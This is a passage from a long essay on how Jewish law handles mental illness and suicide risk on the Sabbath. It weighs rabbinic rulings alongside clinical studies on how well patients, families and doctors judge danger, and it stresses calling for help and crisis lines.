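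Whether someone is classed as a shoteh affects who has to judge the danger. Wosner presumed that every shoteh might harm himself, so the household doesn't have to assess the risk. If a person is depressed but lucid, someone does have to assess it. The law doesn't require a danger to be likely, as the rule about childbirth shows, so the presumption can apply even though it may seem unfair, since most people with psychosis never kill themselves or anyone else.

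Panic attacks produce the sharpest disagreement. They rarely endanger a healthy person, and Sheilot usually does not permit breaking the Sabbath for them. Wosner, however, extended to terrified adults the rule that rescuers may break down a door to reach a child locked inside. Rashi thought the child was already terrified when the rescuers acted, while Maimonides had them act in case he became so. Wosner took account of Maimonides's reading. Fried and Resnikoff infer that a person who feels an attack coming may not have to wait for it to start, and could even drive to a therapist if nothing less would calm him. They hesitate to turn this into a general permission, partly because they doubt that shock kills healthy people. Their doubt is reasonable, and it weakens Wosner's rule more for healthy people than for those with heart disease.

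### Suffering without danger

Many people with a mental illness are neither insane nor in danger. The rabbi of a congregation of more than four hundred families wrote to Fried and Resnikoff about members with depression, PTSD, panic attacks or an urge to harm themselves. Some could prevent an attack by distracting themselves, but the distraction might involve electricity, hard exercise, or even writing or sewing, which the Torah forbids on the Sabbath. The professionals treating them had convinced him that nobody was in immediate danger.

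Fried and Resnikoff agreed that these people were of sound mind. They would not rule out danger to life for those who harm themselves, since self-harm is one of the best predictors of suicide. They would treat suicidal depression as danger to life without question. For everyone else, they needed another basis for leniency.

The Israeli rabbi Yonatan Rosensweig had already proposed one in *Nafshi BiShe'elati*, written with Dr Shmuel Harris and published in English in 2025. Ekstein's *A Halakhic Guide to Dealing with Mental Illness* describes it as the first systematic approach to applying Jewish law to mental health. Rosensweig compares mental illnesses to physical ones by how far they stop a person from functioning. A condition that hardly affects daily life is like a slight ache. One that makes the main parts of life difficult is like a physical illness that affects the whole body without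 endangering it, so the patient may ask a non-Jew to do forbidden work for him, or do it himself in an unusual way. A condition that cuts him off from work, relationships or other central parts of life for a long time is like danger to a limb, and he may break rabbinic prohibitions in the ordinary way.

Fried and Resnikoff, who call Rosensweig their teacher, see two problems with his view. A lost limb is permanent, but a depressed woman who can't function on the Sabbath may be able to resume her life on Sunday, so the comparison fits her only if the weekly interruption would set back her recovery permanently or indefinitely. Rosensweig's test also measures what people can do, not how much they suffer, so a man who holds down a job but has a few hours of unbearable anguish each week would get less leniency than his pain seems to deserve.

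They propose judging by suffering instead. The Talmud lets a person drain a painful boil on the Sabbath, and Gombiner concluded that extreme suffering sets aside rabbinic prohibitions in general. They add that work done only to relieve anguish breaks at most a rabbinic prohibition, because the person has no use for the product. A woman who sews to get through an attack doesn't need the stitches, just as the melancholic who put out the lamp didn't need the charcoal.

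Fried and Resnikoff acknowledge that the precedents are thin. Yair Bacharach, a seventeenth-century German rabbi, refused to extend the leniency to killing the fleas that kept people awake in summer, because one kind of suffering can't be compared with another. Auerbach reportedly treated the boil as a special case. Fried and Resnikoff therefore want people to change how they do the work if they possibly can. Someone who needs to sew can stitch a rag that he will throw away, and someone who needs to run can do it in his Sabbath clothes. If no change would help, he may rely on Gombiner.

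Somebody must still decide whether the suffering is severe enough. Fried and Resnikoff compare the sufferer to the patient who says "I need" on Yom Kippur, but worry that relying on his word alone would be too permissive. They cite research showing that people both overstate and understate pain, and suggest combining what he reports with outward signs such as panic attacks. His word should count for a lot, because a person can feel anguish as directly as hunger.

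In the most extreme cases, Resnikoff and Fried would consider setting aside even Torah prohibitions if the suffering has no foreseeable end. They rely partly on the Talmud's remark that endless torture might have broken three biblical heroes who were ready to die rather than worship an idol. Resnikoff would ask whether the pain is unbearable, and Fried would ask whether the person would rather be dead. Fried's test adds little, because anyone who answers yes may already be in danger of suicide, a danger that justifies breaking the Sabbath without any argument about torture.

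### A call from the hospital

In Sheilot's *Phone Calls on Shabbat*, a parent asks whether a seventeen-year-old daughter, who has been in hospital for a month with suicidal tendencies, may call home on the Sabbath and whether the family may carry a phone. During attacks she needs conversation and encouragement to keep from injuring herself, and the staff are often unavailable. The answer permits the conversation if it is necessary to prevent self-harm and the parent can't be at her side.

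This applies Feinstein's reasoning to an ordinary family. The girl is lucid enough to know what helps her, so nobody has to classify her as a shoteh (legally incompetent) or argue about her future Sabbath observance. She is under supervision, but that removes the danger only if someone comes when she needs help.

The answer doesn't cover carrying the phone, but permission to take the call would be useless if the phone were out of reach. It also doesn't cover who decides whether a particular call is necessary. The parent can't tell before answering, so the safe course is to pick up every time. If the girl only wants to chat, the parent can end the call kindly once it is clear that she is safe. Before the Sabbath, the parent could ask the ward to name a nurse who will sit with the girl during an attack. If that works, the calls may no longer be necessary, but the nurse is not an equal substitute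 if the girl says that only her mother's voice helps.

### Medicines and music

Most psychiatric medicines raise a smaller legal problem, because swallowing a tablet is not work that the Torah forbids. Sefaria's *Choleh on Shabbos (328)* explains that the rabbis banned treatment for mild pain because people might grind herbs to make a remedy. According to Fried and Resnikoff, that ban does not apply to a person who counts as ill, even if he is in no danger. A woman who takes an antidepressant for an illness that seriously affects her life can therefore take it on the Sabbath.

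It makes more sense to apply Rosensweig's test to how a patient would be without his medication than to how he is while taking it. A man with bipolar disorder may feel and function well because he takes lithium every day, and on a strict reading of the test he has nothing worse than a slight ache. But if missing doses could bring back mania, he should take the lithium on time.

If a patient runs out of psychiatric medicine on Friday night, someone may have to drive to get more, and whether that is allowed depends on the danger of waiting. Many medicines can wait until nightfall on Saturday, and if the patient's doctor or pharmacist says a dose can wait, the family should keep the Sabbath. Other medicines allow less delay. A patient who misses more than two days of clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia that has not responded to other treatment, normally has to start again from a low dose, and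 may relapse in the meantime. An ordinary Sabbath is too short to cause this by itself, but a two-day festival next to a Sabbath is long enough.

Music is closer to ibn Adret's game. Maimonides recommended songs, gardens and beautiful buildings for melancholy. In *On Halacha and Mental Health*, an interview with Rosensweig, Preskovsky asks whether someone with severe depression may listen to music on the Sabbath. Under Rosensweig's categories, a person whose illness makes life difficult could ask a non-Jew to switch on a player, or switch it on himself in an unusual way. If he knows on Friday that he will need music, he can start the player before sunset and leave it on, which avoids most of the problem.

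Taking lithium can also make the Yom Kippur fast physically dangerous. A patient who drinks nothing for twenty-five hours may become dehydrated, which can raise the lithium in his blood to a toxic level. If his doctor warns him of this, he has to drink, even if he has been stable for years and feels able to fast.

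## Who judges a risk or threat of suicide?

Suppose a woman tells her family on Friday night that she is going to kill herself. They have to decide whether she is really at risk, and whether to trust her opinion, their own or a psychiatrist's. They may also have to ask whether Jewish law sets the Sabbath aside for a danger that she would create herself. A psychiatrist can help assess her state of mind, but not settle that legal question.

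Of the rabbis who refuse to break the law in response to a suicide threat, some doubt the threat, while others believe it but still refuse.

### A mother's threat

David Zvi Hoffmann, who headed the Orthodox rabbinical seminary in Berlin in the early twentieth century, heard from a young man at business school whose father had told him to write there on the Sabbath. The young man didn't want to, but his mother said she would kill herself if he disobeyed and a quarrel broke out at home.

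In a responsum that Grossman translates (Melamed Leho'il 1:61), Hoffmann ruled that people may not break the Sabbath for a danger of this kind, because the mother would be acting deliberately and trying to turn her son against the Torah. If such threats justified breaking the Sabbath, anyone could use one to make another person sin. Hoffmann wouldn't let the son write even with his left hand, which breaks only a rabbinic prohibition.

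The argument about other people's threats holds even if this mother is sincere, since the next person may not be. But it applies only when someone uses a threat to get something. The argument that she would be acting deliberately applies much more widely, as another of Hoffmann's rulings shows.

Jewish Vues' *Standing Up for Judaism* describes a newly married woman who turned out to be pregnant by another man, a kohen (a man of priestly descent). Her husband demanded a divorce. The Torah forbids a kohen to marry a divorcee, so someone asked Hoffmann to annul the marriage instead and let her marry the child's father. People feared that she would otherwise take her own life out of shame. Hoffmann ruled that her marriage was valid and that the fear of suicide, however real, did not permit her to marry the kohen. He said her rabbi should urge her to repent and trust in God's mercy.

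Jewish Vues explains both rulings as resistance to a trend and suggests that Hoffmann might have been more flexible about an isolated case. This explanation fits the business student's case but fits the pregnant woman's poorly, because nothing in the account indicates that she was threatening anyone. The ruling in her case has to rest on the harsher argument that one person's choice to die does not suspend the law for others.

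Shlomo Zafrani, a modern rabbinic judge, ruled similarly in the case of a bankrupt businessman who told his sister, a senior bank official, that he would kill himself unless she embezzled money to pay his debts. She believed him and stole the money. Zafrani called this outright theft. His ruling is easier to accept than Hoffmann's second one, because the theft injured people outside the family and the sister could have looked for help that didn't involve stealing.

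### Can a suicidal person help himself?

Yitzchak Zilberstein based his ruling on the person's state of mind when he discussed a pregnant girl who threatened suicide if she could not have an abortion. If she were a shoteh (mentally incompetent), he would permit the abortion, because the danger from her own disordered mind would be beyond her control, like a threat from a stranger who meant to kill her. But he held that the threat alone does not make her a shoteh if she is otherwise lucid and rational, and in that case he forbids the abortion. He applied the same rule to patients who said they would kill themselves without gender-reassignment surgery, which he regards as forbidden sterilisation.

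Zilberstein cites Hoffmann and also argues that the duty to help applies only to someone who cannot help himself. If a lucid person could keep himself alive but refuses to, nobody else has to break the law for him, even if he dies.

The Mishnah has a similar rule about a donkey that has collapsed under its load (Bava Metzia 2:10). A passer-by must help the owner unload it, but not if the owner sits down and leaves him to do all the work. If the owner is old or ill, however, the passer-by must unload the donkey alone. So even on this principle, it matters whether a suicidal person is more like the idle owner or the sick one.

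Zilberstein's test is also narrower than his reason for it. His reason is that the danger is beyond the person's control, but his test is whether the person is a shoteh. A man with severe depression may do his job well and argue clearly while believing, because of his illness, that nothing can improve. He would not be a shoteh under most of the definitions in the previous section, yet he can't decide to stop being ill. Fried and Resnikoff treat suicidal depression as danger to life without asking whether the patient is a shoteh, and Sheilot makes no distinction between a person pursued by bandits and one pursued by himself.

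Jewish law has long had to decide whether a suicide was a free choice, because the answer affects mourning. Gesundheit (2001), in *Suicide*, analyses the second chapter of Semahot, an early rabbinic tractate on death and mourning. The tractate withholds some public rites from a person who knowingly takes his own life, but only if he announced what he was about to do and witnesses saw him go straight on to do it. Otherwise, the presumption is that he did not act knowingly, even if the circumstances strongly suggest that he did. The chapter also tells of two boys who died by suicide because they were terrified of a father's punishment. The rabbis allowed both full rites.

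Later authorities excused many adults as well. They treated a person who acted out of fear or sorrow, or who had lost his mind, as acting under compulsion, and some extended this to people who were drunk, in despair or terminally ill. If despair counts as compulsion, few suicides are deliberate in the sense that Hoffmann and Zilberstein need for their arguments.

Hoffmann could reply that these presumptions were a kindness to mourners. That is partly true, since Gesundheit notes that rabbis relied on some very improbable ones to protect a family's honour. But it would be strange for the law to treat a man's despair as compulsion after his death if it had treated it as free choice while someone could still have saved him.

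Clinical experience also supports the view that few suicides are free choices. Michael Bunzel, head of psychiatry at a hospital in Bnei Brak, told Where What When that only 3.5% of people who attempt suicide really want to die. He gave no source for the figure, and intention is hard to measure, so it shows at most that a psychiatrist with many Orthodox patients thinks a settled wish to die is rare.

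### Must people rescue someone who wants to die?

The Talmud bases the duty to rescue a person on both the duty to return lost property and a verse that forbids standing idly by another person's blood. Joseph Babad, a nineteenth-century Galician rabbi, wrote the Minchat Chinuch, a commentary on a medieval list of the commandments. In it, he pointed out that nobody has to return property that its owner threw away on purpose, and he suggested that nobody has to rescue a person who is deliberately ending his life either.

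*To Dissuade a Would-Be Suicide*, an older responsum from the Central Conference of American Rabbis (CCAR), a Reform body, offers Babad a stronger precedent. If a man keeps selling himself into slavery, the community may stop ransoming him after the second time, because by then his intention is clear. But this precedent also counts against Babad, because the community ransoms the man the first two times on the assumption that poverty or some other pressure may have driven him to it, and a suicidal person deserves at least the same assumption.

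Most other authorities reject the comparison with property. Finchas cites Ovadia Yosef, who answered that a person owns his possessions but not his life, which belongs to God. *The Obligation to Save Life*, a 1998 article in the medical-ethics journal *ASSIA*, finds the same distinction in medieval commentators. Meir of Rothenburg, the leading German authority of the thirteenth century, applied it to two Jews held for ransom. One paid for both, and the other refused to repay him because he had never asked to be freed. Meir ruled that the second man owed the money, reasoning that people must save a drowning man even if he shouts that he doesn't want to be saved.

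*Under Fire* (Grossman, 2023) reports that Moshe Feinstein also strongly disagreed with Babad. The Revid Hazahav, a commentary on the Torah, accepts the exemption in theory but requires rescue in practice, because it presumes that a person who attempts suicide is mentally deranged. The commentary seems to contradict itself on whether this presumption covers everyone or only people already known to be ill. A bystander in an emergency usually can't find out, so he should presume illness.

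Babad's exemption would leave a passer-by free to help on a weekday, but it could stop him on the Sabbath, since a rescue that nobody is obliged to make does not seem to justify forbidden work. Jacob Reischer, an early eighteenth-century authority, forbade breaking the Sabbath for people who had deliberately endangered themselves. Chaim Yosef David Azulai, writing later in the century, thought it obvious that people should break the Sabbath to save them, and Yosef followed him. Their position fits Shmuel's proof better, because "live by them" sets no condition on how the danger arose. *Laws Concerning One Who is Critically Ill* permits breaking the Sabbath to save someone who is attempting suicide "for any reason".

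The rescuer does not have to risk his own life. CCAR cites Judah Gershuni's answer to a soldier on the Suez Canal who asked whether he had to rescue comrades who went swimming despite enemy snipers. Gershuni let him take a small risk to save men in much greater danger. The Reform responsum reaches a similar conclusion about suicide, but still requires an earnest effort to dissuade the person.

Hoffmann may still have been right not to let the son write in class. The son could refuse to write and still use the telephone on the Sabbath to get help for his mother. Calling for help would not give her what she demanded, so it would not encourage other people to make threats. But Hoffmann also argued that she would be acting deliberately, and if a deliberate danger never sets the Sabbath aside, the son may not make the call either. Zilberstein's argument about people who can help themselves would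 also forbid calling for help when the person is lucid, which is a strong reason to reject that argument.

### Why did Sternbuch and Wosner distrust the doctors?

Moshe Sternbuch, a contemporary Jerusalem posek, discussed unmarried girls who became pregnant and threatened to kill themselves if they could not have abortions. He agreed that a serious danger of suicide would justify an abortion, as any other danger to the mother's life would. But he was inclined to dismiss the threats, and he would not automatically accept the assessments of mental health professionals, which he thought were often speculative. He wanted a leading rabbi to decide each case.

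Shmuel Wosner was asked about a woman whose unborn child had several fatal heart defects. Her doctor thought knowing this endangered her mental health. Wosner replied that doctors sometimes "greatly exaggerate" danger, and that there was no basis here for finding even a possible danger to life. He told the people around her to calm her.

A doctor's warning is usually treated very differently. Maimonides, in *Mishneh Torah, Sabbath*, lets one doctor's warning prevail over another's reassurance, though the first doctor may also be exaggerating. Wosner himself was much more lenient about mental illness on the Sabbath, presuming that any shoteh might harm himself.

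Wosner's case differs mainly because it concerned abortion. He feared that leniency would encourage "the murder of fetuses", so for him a false alarm could end a life, whereas on the Sabbath it leads to a needless journey or telephone call. The doctor's warning was also much less definite than a psychiatrist's fear that a patient will kill herself tonight. The doctor expected bad news to harm the woman's mental health, and according to Grossman, Wosner did not even mention suicide.

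It explains less of Sternbuch's view, because his objection that psychiatric assessments are often speculation would apply on the Sabbath too. Some of his distrust may reflect older tensions between rabbis and psychiatry. Bunzel recalls that authorities such as Feinstein were wary of psychological treatment because much of it rested on ideas opposed to the Torah. Bunzel says relations have improved greatly over about thirty years, partly because more practitioners are now observant.

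Even so, Sternbuch's doubts need not affect rulings about the Sabbath. A psychiatrist who says that a patient might die, but can't be sure, has not proved that an abortion is necessary. She has still described a possible danger to life, which is all the Sabbath rule requires. There is also usually time to consult a leading rabbi during a pregnancy, but there may not be in a crisis on Friday night.

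Sternbuch also distinguishes between healthy and ill women, but his reason comes from the law of abortion. Jewish law allows people to kill a pursuer to save his victim, and some authorities permit an abortion by treating the fetus as the mother's pursuer. Sternbuch argues that a healthy woman who threatens suicide is pursuing herself, so the fetus is not to blame. If she is mentally ill, she is acting under compulsion, and the fetus may count as the pursuer again. Grossman infers that Sternbuch might agree with Zilberstein that a threat from a healthy person never justifies breaking the law. That is possible, but telephoning for help on the Sabbath kills no one, so nobody has to identify a pursuer before doing it.

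### Four people on a Friday night

A student staying with an observant family says that he is thinking about suicide and is afraid to be alone. The rule that "the heart knows" fits him better than it fitted the father with the tight chest, because other people learn of the student's thoughts mainly from what he says. The family should get help at once, even if a guest who is a doctor thinks the student is only upset. The student's word is enough to establish that he needs help, but it doesn't entitle him to a treatment that doctors know to be useless.

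If a woman says she is fine but the psychiatrist who saw her that afternoon is still worried, the psychiatrist's warning outweighs her denial under Rabbi Yannai's ruling. Her denial is especially weak evidence because she may be hiding how she feels out of shame or fear of going to hospital. Her family should follow the psychiatrist's instructions, even if that means driving on the Sabbath.

If another doctor agreed with the patient, the two of them would outvote the psychiatrist under the Yom Kippur rules. Following that majority would be as risky here as it was for the woman with anorexia, unless the second doctor has assessed the patient carefully and can rule out the danger.

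In the next case, a young man has suddenly withdrawn from his friends and his parents are frightened for him, but no clinician is involved. Cohen (2022), in *Phone in Life-Threatening Situation*, was asked about a young man whom people only suspected of being suicidal. He ruled that they may answer his calls on the Sabbath and must call him when there is concern. This agrees with the opinion in Karo's code that everyone is something of an expert when a life may be in danger.

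If the young man tells his parents that nothing is wrong, the handbook rule about believing a patient when no doctor is present is a poor one to follow, since he may be concealing the danger. The parents can telephone his doctor or a crisis line and describe what they have seen, without first being certain that he is in danger.

Finally, a father who resents his daughter's religious observance says he will kill himself unless she drives to a family party. Abraham, in *On the Disabled and Threats of Suicide*, distinguishes a threat made to get a result from a truthful statement of intent. He was writing about an Israeli woman whom the courts had convicted of making threats because she spoke of suicide in a letter to her judge. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction, partly because punishing such statements could discourage people from speaking about their distress. Abraham thinks an honest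 statement resembles expert testimony about what will happen, and that distinguishing it from a threat is a problem of diagnosis.

The distinction is useful, but the father may both want to control his daughter and be in real danger. If she is in doubt, she has to protect his life, even though a criminal court in doubt can acquit him. Bunzel lists the belief that suicide threats are empty among the myths he wants to correct.

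So she should not drive to the party, but she should take the threat seriously, make sure that someone stays with him, and telephone for help. If he was only trying to manipulate her, he will talk to a crisis worker instead of getting what he demanded, and she will have done nothing wrong. If he is too ill to control his actions, Zilberstein's own reasoning might let her give in. But she would first need good reason to think that going would make him safer, and a clinician can judge that better than she can.

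### What to do on the Sabbath

Recent rabbinic guidance is much clearer than the old disputes. In April 2020, the Rabbinical Council of America, an Orthodox association, issued instructions for people isolated by the pandemic. Passover and the Sabbath that year formed a three-day period when observant Jews would normally avoid using the telephone. *Ensuring Everyone a Safe Passover* (2020) requires anyone who feels at risk to telephone for help. People whose mental health may deteriorate must not wait until they have suicidal thoughts. Relatives and friends whom they might call must leave their phones on, check who is calling, and talk for as long as necessary. They may also telephone a person they are worried about.

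The Forward's *With rabbinic approval, a mental health hotline for Orthodox Jews answers* reports that two prominent rabbis, David Cohen and Shmuel Meir Katz, approved calls to the Amudim hotline during the same festival for people in acute distress. If the call was only preventive, rabbis asked callers to use the phone in an unusual way, such as dialling with a knuckle. According to Avraham Kahan, a rabbinic judge quoted by VINnews, this does not apply to anyone in an acute crisis, who should use whatever way is fastest. Hatzalah Cleveland's *Calling Hatzalah on Shabbos* (2025), a letter from a volunteer ambulance service, defines an emergency to include even a slight risk that a patient's condition will become life-threatening.

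Clinical advice for a bystander is to start by asking the person directly and calmly whether he is thinking about suicide. Bunzel says that asking does not increase the risk. Hadassah Zirkind, who founded an Orthodox suicide-prevention organisation and has survived a suicide attempt, gives the same advice in a letter to The Yeshiva World. She says that nobody should leave a person in immediate danger alone, and that anyone who is not with him should stay on the phone. The bystander should also listen without judging him, contact a professional who knows him, and help to put anything dangerous out of reach. She writes that people must use a crisis line on the Sabbath just as they would call an ambulance for a heart attack, but tells them to ask a rabbi about calls that are only preventive. The Rabbinical Council's instructions already answer that question for anyone at risk.

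The sources differ on when to call emergency services. Zirkind, writing for families in North America, advises calling 911 only as a last resort and telling the operator that it is a mental health crisis. The Rabbinical Council says to call 911 whenever the danger is immediate. Healthwise's *911 Disposition_Suicide Risk Maternal Mental Health* (2024), a page for patients, also recommends an ambulance to hospital for people at high risk, and gives 988 as the number of the American Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. Most of this advice is compatible. A family should call emergency services if the person may act soon or they can't keep him safe, and mention the mental health crisis so that the right team comes. If the danger seems less immediate, they can call 988, or the local crisis line in another country, and ask what to do next.

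## How accurately do patients and clinicians judge danger?

The rabbis who believed a patient over a hundred doctors assumed, in part, that he could sense a danger the doctors had missed. Medical researchers have since tested versions of that assumption. People who say that something is wrong, especially the parents of sick children, are right often enough to be taken seriously, and they are more reliable than people who say that they are fine.

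### Parents who think their child is getting worse

In 2020, after several serious incidents, a Melbourne health service told staff in its emergency department and children's wards to ask parents "Are you worried your child is getting worse?" each time before measuring vital signs such as heart rate and breathing rate. Monash Health's *Trust the parents* explains that staff now had to ask about a family's concerns instead of waiting for the family to raise them.

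In *When a parent is worried that their child is getting worse, listen!*, Mills, Lin and colleagues (2025) analysed nearly 190,000 answers about more than 24,000 children, collected over 26 months. Fewer than 5% expressed worry.

| What happened to the child | Caregiver worried | No worry recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Went to intensive care | 6.9% | 1.8% |
| Needed a ventilator | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Died during the admission | 0.1% | 0.02% |

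After adjusting for other factors, Mills and colleagues found that a caregiver's worry was more strongly associated with intensive care than any abnormal vital sign was. Monash University's *Research finds a parent's intuition for their child's health is hard to beat* more cautiously describes the two as equally strong. In about 19% of cases, the worry came before any vital sign was abnormal, typically by more than seven hours. Some parents notice trouble this early probably because they know how their child normally behaves.

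The study has several weaknesses. According to HealthDay's *Caregiver concern can be key to identifying critical illness in hospitalized children* (2025), only 24,239 of the 73,845 eligible children had a recorded answer, and staff may have asked more often when a child already looked ill. Staff also knew the answers and had instructions to act on them, so a parent's worry may have helped send some children to intensive care.

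Among children with a worried caregiver, 93% never went to intensive care. Some children with no recorded caregiver worry did go, and they were the majority of those who went if no more than about a fifth of all the children had a worried caregiver.

An earlier Belgian study, *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel et al., 2012), followed 3,890 children who saw a doctor outside hospital. The doctors judged 3,369 of them not to be seriously ill, but six of these later went into hospital with a serious infection. In two of the six cases, the doctor had felt that something was wrong despite the reassuring examination. Acting on that feeling every time would have caught those two children but also raised 44 false alarms. One of the things most likely to prompt the feeling was a parent's remark that the illness was unlike any the child had had before.

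Jewish law classes a parent as a layperson, whose warning no longer counts once a doctor denies the danger. The Australian results suggest that this rule is too strict for a baby, who cannot say "I need". A mother who says on Friday night that her son's cry sounds wrong has known him all his life, while the doctor at the table may have met him an hour ago. The family could stay within the existing rules by asking the doctor whether she can still rule out danger after hearing what the mother noticed.

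### Patients and families who call for a second team

Martha Mills died in 2021, aged thirteen. She had injured her pancreas in a fall from her bicycle and developed sepsis in hospital, where staff did not respond to her family's concerns. A coroner found that she would probably have survived if staff had moved her to intensive care earlier.

Under Martha's Rule, which hospitals in England began to introduce in 2024, staff ask patients at least once a day whether they feel better or worse. Patients, relatives and staff can also call for an urgent review by another team if they think nobody is responding to a patient's decline. A patient who calls is often disagreeing with the people treating him, so these calls are a rough modern counterpart to the Talmud's case. NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) covers the 13,481 calls made up to that month.

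| Who called | Calls | Share in which the patient was acutely deteriorating |
|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 20% |
| Member of staff | 1,937 | 60% |

Patients were right about the deterioration in one in five of their calls, which is a good rate for a telephone call. Staff were right three times as often, which suggests that training helps. The comparison is a little unfair to patients, because those who are getting worse quickly may be too ill to telephone, and a relative or nurse will call for them.

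Acute deterioration does not always mean danger to life. In 42% of the calls that identified it, the reviewing team gave advice and changed nothing. Only 574 calls, about 4% of the total, led to a transfer to intensive care, another hospital or specialist care. More than a third of the calls that were wrong about deterioration still concerned a real clinical problem, such as a delayed test or a mistake with medication.

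Hospitals watch for decline with early warning scores, which combine measurements such as heart rate and temperature. Don't Forget the Bubbles, a website on children's medicine, cites a 2022 review of 15 studies in which hospitals that used such scores for children had fewer deaths. In the English figures, staff had recorded a score before 2,255 of the deterioration calls made between June 2025 and March 2026. In 81% of these calls the score was too low to trigger a review, but more than two-thirds of those low-score calls led to a transfer or a change in treatment.

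Those callers had noticed something that the score didn't reflect. Their calls don't show that the score usually fails, though, because people seldom need to call when a doctor has already come to the bedside because of the patient's score.

The daily question prompted 448 of the calls that identified deterioration, and 80% of these led to a transfer or a change in treatment. This is encouraging evidence that patients can sense when they are getting worse, but the figures similarly leave out everyone who answered "worse" and was in no danger. NHS England advises caution because it collects the figures to manage the scheme, not to compare ways of detecting illness.

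Use of Martha's Rule is still growing. NHS England's *NHS to expand ‘life-saving’ Martha’s Rule to all A&Es* (2026) reports 19,177 calls by July 2026, including a record 1,678 that month. Hospitals are to extend the scheme to emergency departments by March 2028, which would cover a patient like the father with the tight chest. A pilot in emergency departments produced only 69 calls, too few to show how accurately such patients judge danger.

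A patient's silence does not show that he is safe. NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha's Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026) describes an evaluation at three hospitals, which found that the scheme was harder to use for isolated people, older adults, and patients with cognitive impairments or language difficulties. Relatives' worries also tend to go unrecorded. In *Patients', Relatives' and Healthcare Professionals' Experiences and Perceptions of Raising Concerns*, researchers interviewed twelve patients who had deteriorated badly and found a relative's concern in the case notes of only one.

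Some relatives may not recognise the danger. *The role of healthcare providers and caregivers in monitoring critically ill children*, a qualitative study from a hospital in southern Malawi, cautions that carers with little medical knowledge may be slow to report convulsions or trouble breathing.

### Feeling well with low blood sugar

Diabetes is a harder test of the idea that "the heart knows", meaning that patients know their own condition. Insulin lowers blood sugar, and if a person takes it and then eats nothing, their blood sugar can fall too low (hypoglycaemia). Normally the body responds by releasing adrenaline, which causes sweating, trembling and hunger, and the person eats. After repeated episodes, the body may not release adrenaline until blood sugar is even lower, or may release hardly any. The first sign may then be confusion, because the brain is already short of sugar, and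 a seizure or unconsciousness can follow.

Geddes and colleagues (2008), in *Prevalence of impaired awareness of hypoglycaemia in adults with Type 1 diabetes*, questioned 518 people at a hospital clinic. About one in five had lost some of the ability to feel low blood sugar. Over the previous year, this group had needed someone else's help for low blood sugar about six times as often as the rest. The researchers relied on patients' memories, and a person may not remember an episode that confused him.

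In *Relationship Between Sensor-Detected Hypoglycemia and Patient-Reported Hypoglycemia* (Divilly and colleagues, 2024), about 600 adults on insulin wore a glucose sensor on their skin for ten weeks without seeing its readings, and recorded in an app whenever they felt that their blood sugar was low. They didn't report most of the lows that the sensor detected, and they often felt low when it showed a normal level. Sensors also make mistakes, especially during sleep, when pressure on the device can produce a false low reading, but the gap is too large for sensor errors alone to explain.

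Fasting makes the problem worse. A woman with type 1 diabetes expects to be hungry, weak and headachy by the afternoon of Yom Kippur, so she may mistake the warning signs she still has for ordinary discomfort. When she says she feels well enough to keep fasting, her blood sugar may already be affecting her judgment. That would be an almost literal case of the confusion from illness in Rabbi Yannai's ruling.

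She should therefore agree with her doctor before the fast on how much insulin to take, when to check her blood sugar, and the level at which she must eat or drink. Doctors commonly treat a reading below 3.9 millimoles per litre (70 milligrams per decilitre) as low. If her reading falls below the agreed level, she already has her doctor's instruction to eat, however she feels.

If she feels low and the meter shows a normal level, she can check again, but she should eat without waiting if she can't test or still feels unwell. Ignoring a real low could kill her, while eating unnecessarily would break her fast and perhaps raise her blood sugar for a few hours.

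### Can anyone foresee a suicide?

No quick test can settle a disagreement about suicide risk, as a glucose meter can for blood sugar. Families and clinicians depend on what the person says and does, and some hospitals also use models that calculate risk from health records.

Franklin and colleagues (2017), in *Risk Factors for Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors*, pooled 365 studies from fifty years of research and found that the known risk factors predicted suicide only slightly better than chance. Large and colleagues (2016) pooled studies that sorted psychiatric patients into higher-risk and lower-risk groups. About 5% of the higher-risk patients died by suicide over an average of about five years, and nearly half of all the suicides were among lower-risk patients.

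*Prediction of Suicide Attempts Using Clinician Assessment, Patient Self-report, and Electronic Health Records* (Nock and colleagues, 2022) compared these three sources in 1,818 patients who came to an American emergency department with psychiatric problems. The researchers followed up as many of them as they could for six months. The clinicians' estimates predicted later suicide attempts poorly. Models that included the patients' answers to a questionnaire did better, so those answers contained information that the clinicians had missed or misjudged. But the study included only patients willing to fill in a long questionnaire, and the researchers were predicting attempts, most of which are not fatal.

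Machine learning models predict suicide and self-harm poorly, even with large amounts of data. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies based on more than 35 million health records. Among people who later died by suicide or came to hospital after harming themselves, the models had classed more than half as low risk. Of the people they classed as high risk, about 6% died by suicide.

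Moshe Sternbuch therefore had some reason to call psychiatric assessments speculative, but an assessment that a patient is safe is speculative too. Because of this uncertainty, England's health guidelines have recommended since 2022 that clinicians ask what a person needs after self-harm, and not use risk scores or labels such as "low risk" to decide who gets help.

### Sixteen deaths and a thousand warnings

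Predictions of suicide produce so many false alarms partly because suicide is rare, and the same problem affects predictions of any rare danger. Suppose that 20 out of 10,000 people will die of some cause within a year, and that a test catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of everyone else.

| | Will die | Will not die | Total | Chance of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 998 | 1,014 | 1.6% |
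| Not flagged | 4 | 8,982 | 8,986 | 0.04% |
| Everyone | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 | 0.2% |

The test is quite good, since it flags four out of five of the people who will die. But for each of those people, it also flags about 62 who will live, because far more people live than die. A flagged person will almost certainly live, despite being eight times as likely to die as the average person.

Whether to act on such a test depends on what acting involves. Suppose a follow-up visit would prevent a quarter of the deaths among the people flagged. The visits would save four lives, or about one for every 250 visits. Most people would think that worthwhile if each visit took an hour. If acting meant locking each person in a hospital ward for two weeks, 998 people would lose their freedom needlessly, and others might learn to hide how they felt.

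False alarms also tie up ambulances and nurses that someone else may need, and staff who hear too many of them start to ignore real alarms.

Under Jewish law, a family that drives to the hospital on the Sabbath in good faith does not sin, even if the drive proves needless. The law also limits the number of alarms by excluding risks that people do not ordinarily treat as dangerous. Medical tests further limit the consequences of a false alarm. If the father says he needs a hospital, his family has to make a twenty-minute drive, and a cardiogram and blood tests can then show whether he needs anything more.

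### Why a denial tells us less than a claim

In *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (2019), McHugh and colleagues pooled about seventy studies that recorded whether people reported or denied suicidal thoughts. About 41% of those who later died by suicide had reported such thoughts, compared with about 14% of those who did not die by suicide.

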